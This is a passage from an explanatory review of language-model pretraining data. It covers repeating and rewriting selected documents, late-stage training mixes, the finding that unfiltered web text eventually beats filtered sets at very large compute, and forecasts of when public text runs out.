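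The number of passes that did the most damage fell almost in inverse proportion to model size. If the trend held, that number would be about 8 at 7 billion parameters, but this is a twentyfold extrapolation, and the researchers do not consider the trend exact for very large models. Because the repeated documents were chosen at random, the experiment measures only the harm from repetition. Repeating better documents helps only if their quality outweighs that harm.

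### Graded repetition in production

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a full-scale training run that repeated better documents more often. The developers first removed as many duplicates as they could, which reduced the web text from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion documents, and then added back copies of the best ones. They divided the documents into 24 topics, each with 20 quality levels, and trained many small models on different mixtures to decide how much of each topic to include.

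Each topic has an upsampling curve, which gives the number of copies at each quality percentile. The area under the curve determines how many tokens the topic supplies. The developers capped the curve at seven copies, a limit they found by experiment. In the report's example, the bottom 40% of documents get no copies and the top 5% get seven.

The final mix drew 4.5 trillion web tokens from a pool of 8.1 trillion, using about a third of the documents. If we ignore the balance between topics, the top 55% of the pool would have supplied as many tokens without repeats. The developers chose to repeat documents even though fresh, lower-scoring text was available, based on smaller experiments. For instance, when choosing 250 billion tokens from a trillion, they got better results from several copies of the top 5% plus single copies of other documents than from one copy of the top quarter.

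Fang and colleagues, by contrast, found that single copies did just as well when text was abundant. The selection ratio may explain the difference. They kept 1 token in 27 from a dataset that was already highly selected, so even the lowest-ranked documents they kept were good. Keeping 1 in 4 from a broader pool lets in much weaker documents, which makes a second copy of a strong document more useful by comparison.

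*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger run, in which the company Reflection trained Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion unique ones, an average of 1.73 passes. Code averaged 2.3 passes, science and mathematics 2.1, and English web pages 1.5. Multilingual web text averaged only 0.7, so the developers repeated some sources while leaving part of another unused. In their smaller trials, they shrank every source so that it repeated as often as in the final run.

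### Saving selected text for the end

Many developers train on broad text first and switch to selected text late in training, when the learning rate is falling. The idea is that the last text has the most influence on the finished model. Fang and colleagues tested this with 7-billion-parameter models trained on 138 billion tokens, using DCLM-Baseline as the selected text and the more loosely filtered RefinedWeb as the rest:

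| Share of DCLM-Baseline | Mixed in throughout | Saved for the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41.3 | 41.0 |
| 20% | 41.6 | 41.6 |

Timing made no meaningful difference to the average score on the 22 tasks. The amount of selected text mattered more, since a model trained on DCLM-Baseline alone had scored 44.4. The German experiments of Aynetdinov and colleagues also suggest this, because a model that started on random text and then switched to the selected core did worse than one trained on the core throughout.

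The Olmo 3 developers nevertheless finished with a stage of 100 billion tokens, which they call midtraining. It contained 22 billion tokens from the best web pages, along with mathematics, code, questions and answers, and worked reasoning, much of it synthetic. To test a candidate source, they trained an existing model further on 5 billion tokens from that source and 5 billion of web text, then compared the result with that of training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Multiple-choice questions generated from Reddit discussions raised the MMLU score by 3 points in this test.

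Adding a small amount of data late in training can therefore change a benchmark result. But both versions of the test took place at the end of training, so the test does not show that the same questions would have helped less if added earlier. Part of the gain may come from practice with the multiple-choice format.

Saving text for the end of training does not increase the supply, but it has practical advantages. Developers can include text that was not ready when training began, and they can test a source without repeating the whole run. A small source also makes up a larger share of a short stage. For example, 5 billion tokens are 5% of Olmo 3's midtraining but less than 0.1% of its main run.

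### Rewriting good documents

Rewriting documents produces new tokens. Nemotron-CC contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic, and most of the synthetic tokens come from rewriting. A 15-trillion-token run would make 3.4 passes over the 4.4 trillion tokens of original text, but only 2.4 over the full dataset. How much this helps depends on how much a model learns from a second wording of the same content.

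Fang and colleagues have some indirect evidence that even small variations in a text may make repetition more useful. They selected pages with at least 21 near-copies occurring naturally in the crawl. Training on up to four near-copies of each page gave an MMLU score of 37.4, while training four times on a single copy gave 32.4. However, this is only one pair of runs.

A direct test has to compare rewriting with repetition at the best number of passes, because a poorly chosen number would make any alternative look good. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes such a test. A language model rewrites each web document several times in the style of an encyclopedia article, and the researchers train a 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of original and rewritten text, repeating both. Setting the synthetic share to zero gives plain repetition, so a developer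 can tune the number of passes for each mixture and compare the lowest losses.

The closest result so far is the distillation experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which adding an ensemble's output to the real text gave a lower loss than well-tuned repetition alone. This is evidence that synthetic text can help more than another pass over the real text. But the synthetic text came from eight models trained on the same data, and it was new text rather than rephrased documents, so the size of the gain may not carry over to rewriting.

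The usefulness of rewritten text depends heavily on its form. The Olmo 3 developers tested five kinds of synthetic text from Nemotron-CC in their late-stage trials. Question-and-answer pairs improved two groups of benchmarks by 1.5 and 1.9 points, and on science questions they did as well as web pages from the top 5%. The other four kinds, which included condensed versions and lists of facts, did worse than natural text. The comparison was demanding because the developers still had good natural text. A developer who has run out of it would compare the rewrites with repeated pages instead.

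The choice of rewriting model also affects the results. *RePro* (2025) compared two rewriting methods on the same 72 billion tokens of web text, both using versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The resulting 400-million-parameter models averaged 21.7% on 22 tasks when the rewriting model had been trained specifically for rewriting, and 19.9% with the other method.

Generating the rewrites also takes compute. In the megadocs study, the average document had 1,243 tokens and the average rewrite had 708. For each new token, reading the document and writing the rewrite takes about 5.5 operations per parameter of the rewriting model, while training on that token takes 6 per parameter of the trained model. If the two models are the same size, rewriting therefore nearly doubles the compute for the first pass over the new text. A developer can spread the added compute over later runs that use the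 same rewrites.

A rewrite mostly restates information from the original, though it can also add knowledge from the rewriting model, introduce errors or drop details. Developers should therefore count a page and its rewrites together when setting the number of copies. Three passes over a page and its five rewrites expose the model to much the same content 18 times, even though each text appears only three times.

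## Training on the whole corpus when compute outruns data

Graded repetition and rewriting get more training out of good documents, but both still leave much of the crawl unused. Mohri and colleagues studied what a developer should do when compute is plentiful but text is scarce, and concluded that with enough compute, "the best data filter is no data filter". Their title refers to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that simple methods which improve with more compute eventually overtake methods built on human judgement.

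### The lowest loss a dataset allows

They judge a dataset S by the lowest loss that any model trained on it can reach,

L*(S) = min over N and D of L(S, N, D),

with no upper limit on the number of parameters, N, or of training tokens, D. In this sense a filter is worth using only if L* is lower for the filtered text than for the pool.

By the effective-token formula, with unlimited training, a selected subset matches the full pool when each selected token is worth as many pool tokens as the selection ratio (pool size divided by subset size). That ratio is 7.7 for a filter that keeps 13% of the pool and 48 for one that keeps 2.1%. Such high thresholds suggest that training on the full pool should usually give better results, but the formula can't confirm this because it doesn't account for overfitting.

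For their main experiment, Mohri and colleagues drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from the DCLM pool and applied five filters from the DCLM pipeline:

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two common English words such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Documents without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
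| English | Documents that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass the three filters above and several similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | The best RefinedWeb documents by classifier score, without duplicates | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models of several sizes on each dataset, with a separate run for every training length. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered pool, and the pool overtook the filtered sets earlier for larger models. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the pool reached the lowest loss, 3.37, and a larger model would probably have lowered it further.

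By contrast, the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of ever doing as well on the pool as on the first four filtered sets, although its loss on the pool was still falling after 100 billion training tokens.

The pool was the worst dataset at the smallest compute budgets and the best at the largest. Accuracy on three easy benchmarks followed roughly the same pattern, with much more noise. The result is striking because all the test text was in English, while more than 70% of the pool's tokens had failed the English filter.

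DCLM-Baseline had only 14 million tokens in this test, very few for a large model, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million, about seven times its proper share. The pool and the looser filters still did better with enough parameters and training.

However, the regularization may have favoured the pool. They tuned weight decay between 0.1 and 0.5, well below the values that worked best for Kim and colleagues on 200 million tokens. Most of the filtered sets were smaller than that and went through many more passes than the pool, so they probably had more to gain from stronger weight decay. With stronger weight decay, the pool might have taken longer to overtake them.

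### Adding junk on purpose

To test how bad unfiltered text can get before it does lasting harm, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token pool. The first was random strings of words drawn from a list of 10,000 meaningless letter sequences. The second was more Common Crawl documents, with their words shuffled. In the most extreme mixture, the shuffled text was eight times as large as the original pool.

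Both kinds of junk raised the loss of the 15-million-parameter model, but the increase was smaller in larger models. At 330 million parameters, every mixture with shuffled text except the eightfold one gave a lower loss than the plain pool after about 11 billion training tokens. The eightfold mixture's loss was still falling when the run ended at 100 billion tokens.

The experiment shows that a large model can extract information from badly damaged text, not that worthless text is useful. The shuffled documents were new pages, and shuffling a page preserves which words occur together. A model can still learn that "France", "Paris" and "capital" are related from a scrambled sentence that contains all three.

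Random strings contain no such information, and the larger models trained with them mostly only approached the results from the plain pool. Adding 20% random text lowered the loss slightly, though. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the random text acted as a regularizer, or that strings of short words separated by spaces happen to resemble real text.

The one lasting drawback of shuffled text was that the 330-million-parameter model lost its advantage on the first token of a document, because nothing before that token indicates whether the document is shuffled or normal. With more context, the model can distinguish the two and predict accordingly.

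### Why a large model can absorb poor text

Mohri and colleagues argue that model capacity explains this. A large model can handle bad text with components that don't interfere with those it uses for good text, while a small model has to use the same components for both.

They prove a version of this for a simple linear model. Each training example comes from one of k tasks, and each task has a single pattern that links inputs to outputs, plus noise. Inputs from different tasks point in perpendicular directions, so a model can always tell which task it faces. The model is a matrix of rank r, which means that it can store at most r independent patterns. Its lowest possible error is

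σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²ᵨ + noise,

where σ₁ to σᵨ are the strengths of the patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest, and a pattern counts as stronger if its task is more common. The model learns the r strongest patterns and its error consists of the rest. Once r reaches ρ, only the noise remains.

Suppose spam makes up 60% of the data, explanations 25% and dialogue 15%, and the three patterns are otherwise equally strong and have nothing in common. A rank-1 model trained on everything learns only the spam. A rank-2 model learns spam and explanations, and a rank-3 model learns all three. If the developer removes the spam, the rank-1 model learns explanations and the rank-2 model learns both explanations and dialogue. Filtering makes no difference to the rank-3 model's learning of the useful patterns, because it already learned both.

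Mohri and colleagues also cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who found in 2024 that junk text greatly reduced how much knowledge a model could store. That agrees with the capacity argument for small models. But the proposition assumes unlimited data, so it explains why spam stops doing harm but not why large models did better with the rejected text than without it. That gain must come from information in the rejected pages or from regularization, and the experiments don't separate the two.

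### When a filter still helps

Increasing a model's capacity does not protect it from text that looks normal but is false. A model of any size will learn the wrong answer if its training text often gives Copenhagen as the capital of France.

To work out when filtering improves answers, Mohri and colleagues treat a large, fully trained model as a weighted vote among the training documents most similar to the question. Let p be the share of the vote for the right answer. If a filter keeps a share t of the documents with the right answer and a share f of those with a wrong one, both weighted by similarity, the loss on that question falls by

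−ln(p + (1 − p) × f/t).

This is positive only when f is smaller than t, so the filter has to remove wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. These examples show how much the gain depends on p:

| Share of right answers before filtering (p) | f/t | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | −0.51 |
| 95% | 0.2 | −0.04 |
| 95% | 2 | +0.05 |

In the last row, the filter discards relevant correct pages faster than incorrect ones. A strict cutoff can easily do this when it selects for style and removes nearly everything about an obscure subject.

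To estimate p for Common Crawl, they searched it for keywords from MMLU exam questions and had a language model, GPT-5 mini, judge whether the documents they found supported or contradicted the right answer. Most of the documents did neither. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents supported the right answer and 0.23 contradicted it. The averages for astronomy were 2.03 and 0.14, and in world religions no document contradicted the answer.

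The genetics figures put p at about 92%, so even a perfect filter would lower the loss on those questions by only 0.08. But the researchers chose subjects with very rare keywords to make the search practical. Pages that mention a specific gene are probably more reliable than pages about diets, vaccines or elections, where false claims are common and filtering could matter much more. The researchers describe the check as very brief and expect a model trained on the full crawl to learn some errors.

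### From 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion

The 670-million-token sample is about 360,000 times smaller than the DCLM pool, so the researchers also tested larger samples. To save compute they kept only one filter, RefinedWeb. For each model size, they looked for the shortest training run on the pool that beats the lowest loss the same model can reach on RefinedWeb text at any length. The results for the 1-billion-parameter model were roughly as follows:

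| Pool | Passes over the pool before it wins | Training tokens | Compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 0.7 billion | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2 billion tokens | 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ |

When the pool was 15 times larger, models needed about 150 times as many training tokens for the pool to overtake RefinedWeb. Larger models needed fewer passes. A model with 80 million parameters did better on the pool than on RefinedWeb when the pool had 670 million tokens, but not when it had 10 billion. On the larger pool, it would need so many passes that its loss would start to rise before it overtook the model trained on RefinedWeb.

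To extend these results to the full pool, the paper tries two rules for how model size and training length grow together. The first fixes training at 600 tokens per parameter, a ratio taken from DeepSeek V4. The second fixes it at four passes over the pool, which is usually considered safe. For each model size, the paper calculates the pool size at which the crossover satisfies the rule, then fits a power law relating pool size to compute. Both fits predict that the 240-trillion-token pool will overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ FLOPs.

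The two rules agree on compute but describe very different runs. These figures follow from C = 6ND:

| | 600 tokens per parameter | Four passes |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 17 trillion | 170 trillion |
| Training tokens | 10,000 trillion | 960 trillion |
| Passes over the pool | 42 | 4 |

The first run would probably need strong regularization. It has about 14 unique tokens per parameter, and its loss would be lowest after about 18 passes by Chai and Xiong's rule for models without weight decay. The second run avoids that problem but requires a model hundreds of times larger than Beam, which has 501 billion parameters.

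### How far to trust the forecast

Both fits have an R² above 0.99, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because each fit has at most five points, one per model size, and some of the crossovers were themselves extrapolated from runs that stopped too early.

The forecast then extends the line by a factor of 24,000 in pool size and roughly a billion in compute. Compute has to rise about a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in the pool, an exponent of about 2. If the true exponent were 2.2, the crossover would come at about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOPs, and if it were 1.8, at a little over 10²⁹.

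Another way to read the small experiments is to scale the model and the pool up together. The ratio of parameters to pool tokens then stays the same:

| Model on the 670-million-token pool | Equivalent model on the 240-trillion-token pool | Result of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million parameters | 5 trillion | Pool stays behind the first four filters |
| 80 million parameters | 29 trillion | Pool eventually beats RefinedWeb |
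| 330 million parameters | 120 trillion | Pool eventually beats all five filters |
| 1 billion parameters | 360 trillion | Pool beats all five filters, and sooner |

A trillion-parameter model corresponds to one with about 3 million parameters here, smaller than any the researchers trained. Their results therefore favour filtering for models of that size. BETR's fit for the DCLM pool also reaches a kept fraction of 100% at about 10³⁰ FLOPs, but the extrapolation is equally long, and the pool had already gone through rule-based cleaning.

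The definition of the crossover also adds some uncertainty. The pool has to beat the best result RefinedWeb reaches at any training length, which is stricter than beating RefinedWeb at equal compute. But the comparison holds model size fixed, while a developer could spend the same compute training a larger model on RefinedWeb for less time.

RefinedWeb is also only one possible filter. A looser filter keeps more text, so it might outperform the full pool up to a larger compute budget. Mohri and colleagues also did not try weighting documents differently. Instead of applying a cutoff, a developer could train on the whole pool once and repeat the better documents, as the Olmo 3 developers did with the documents above their loose cutoff.

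The full crawl contains far more duplicates than a small random sample of it, so its 240 trillion tokens are less useful for training than the experiments imply. Mohri and colleagues doubt that this changes their general conclusion. A developer could remove duplicates while keeping text of every quality, but the study did not test this separately.

All the models were dense transformers, which use every parameter for every token. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model's ability to absorb junk depends on its total capacity, a mixture of experts might reach the crossover with less compute. But Mohri and colleagues warn that these models may be less stable in training and so need more carefully chosen text.

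They did not study post-training either, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The full crawl contains much more abuse and spam, and a model's loss on clean text doesn't show how it will behave with users. They cite Kenneth Li and colleagues, who argue that pretraining on toxic text makes toxic behaviour easier to remove afterwards, so training on the full crawl could make the assistant's behaviour either better or worse.

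Synthetic text could delay the crossover. If rejected pages help because they contain information, rewriting good pages adds effective tokens to the filtered set, so the unfiltered pool needs more compute to catch up. If rejected pages mainly act as a regularizer, synthetic text may be the better choice at any compute budget.

### Compute at the frontier

A budget of 10³⁰ FLOPs is far beyond any current run. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Kaplan attributes the models' progress largely to better algorithms. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that the figure includes post-training.

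In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, planned for 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOPs. Other companies have already trained models with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates 4.6 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 3, and Mohri and colleagues put the frontier at about 5 × 10²⁶. The predicted crossover is therefore at about 2,000 times the compute of the largest of these existing runs and at least 10,000 times that of most Claude runs.

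*AI in 2030*, published by Epoch AI in September 2025, projects that if trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models in September 2025. Mohri and colleagues cite this forecast for a figure of 10²⁹ FLOPs, a tenth of the crossover.

Physical limits suggest a similar range. In an earlier study, Epoch AI calculated that a data center campus with 1 to 5 gigawatts of power could support a training run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOPs by 2030. According to the news site The Decoder, the same study put the limit from chip production at 9 × 10²⁹ FLOPs, which is still slightly below 10³⁰.

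Growth in compute spending gives a rough date for the crossover. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's is tripling each year. If the largest training run grew fourfold a year from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs in mid-2025, it would reach 10³⁰ around the start of 2031. Starting from 10²⁶ at the end of 2026, it would get there in 2033. Both dates are probably early, because total spending also pays for experiments, post-training and serving users. If better algorithms keep replacing larger runs, as Kaplan's figures suggest they have, the crossover could come much later.

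### When the public text runs out

Common Crawl covers only part of the web. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) gives the most detailed estimate of the total.

One estimate of the amount of text on the indexed web starts with the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion. The average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives some 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of pages.

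They estimate that Common Crawl alone contains 130 trillion tokens, with an interval of 100 trillion to 260 trillion. The DCLM pool, at 240 trillion, is near the top of that range, perhaps because it counts repeated copies of the same pages. They estimate 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including closed platforms such as Facebook. They consider much of that extra text lower in quality, and training on private messages would seriously violate users' privacy.

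At 20 tokens per parameter, a compute-optimal run on D tokens takes 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D² FLOPs. The table uses this to show the budget at which a single pass exhausts each supply:

| Supply | Tokens | Compute-optimal budget for one pass (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 13% of the DCLM pool, as kept by RefinedWeb | 31 trillion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Whole DCLM pool | 240 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁸ |
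| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 trillion | 3 × 10³⁰ |

A compute-optimal run of 10²⁶ FLOPs needs about 18 trillion tokens, nearly five times the size of DCLM-Baseline but only 8% of the DCLM pool it came from. With the same fourfold growth as before, the largest run would use up the whole pool between 2028 and 2030 and the indexed web between 2029 and 2031. Overtraining brings these dates forward because, at 100 tokens per parameter, each budget in the table falls to a fifth.

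In their own forecast, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without a significant loss of performance, and that repetition multiplies its value by three to five. These two adjustments roughly cancel out, leaving about 400 trillion effective tokens. The researchers expected a single training run to use all of them between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, at about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs. If developers overtrain by a factor of five, this would happen a year earlier.

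That schedule now looks too early. In it, the largest datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to 58 trillion in 2026. The Beam run of 2026 used 13.7 trillion unique tokens, and a compute-optimal run at the level of most Claude models would need less than 18 trillion. But the leading companies don't publish their dataset sizes, and some may overtrain heavily.

The forecast also depends on the discount for quality. If developers could use all the text instead of about a fifth of it, the effective stock would be five times larger, and the budget that exhausts it would be 25 times larger, or about 10³⁰ FLOPs. This is an upper limit because it treats rejected and selected pages as equally useful. Mohri and colleagues found that rejected pages eventually help, but did not find that they help as much as selected ones.

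Villalobos and colleagues expect the stock of web text to grow by at most 10% a year, so new text will add little. Language models also generate a rising share of that new text. The DCLM pool ends in 2022 and contains very little model-generated text, so Mohri and colleagues could not tell whether such text would weaken the case for training on the whole corpus.

One compute-optimal pass over the DCLM pool takes about a sixtieth of the compute at which filtering is predicted to stop being useful. If that forecast is right, a developer with a compute budget between those two amounts could train on every page but would get a better model by repeating the pages that pass RefinedWeb's rules.
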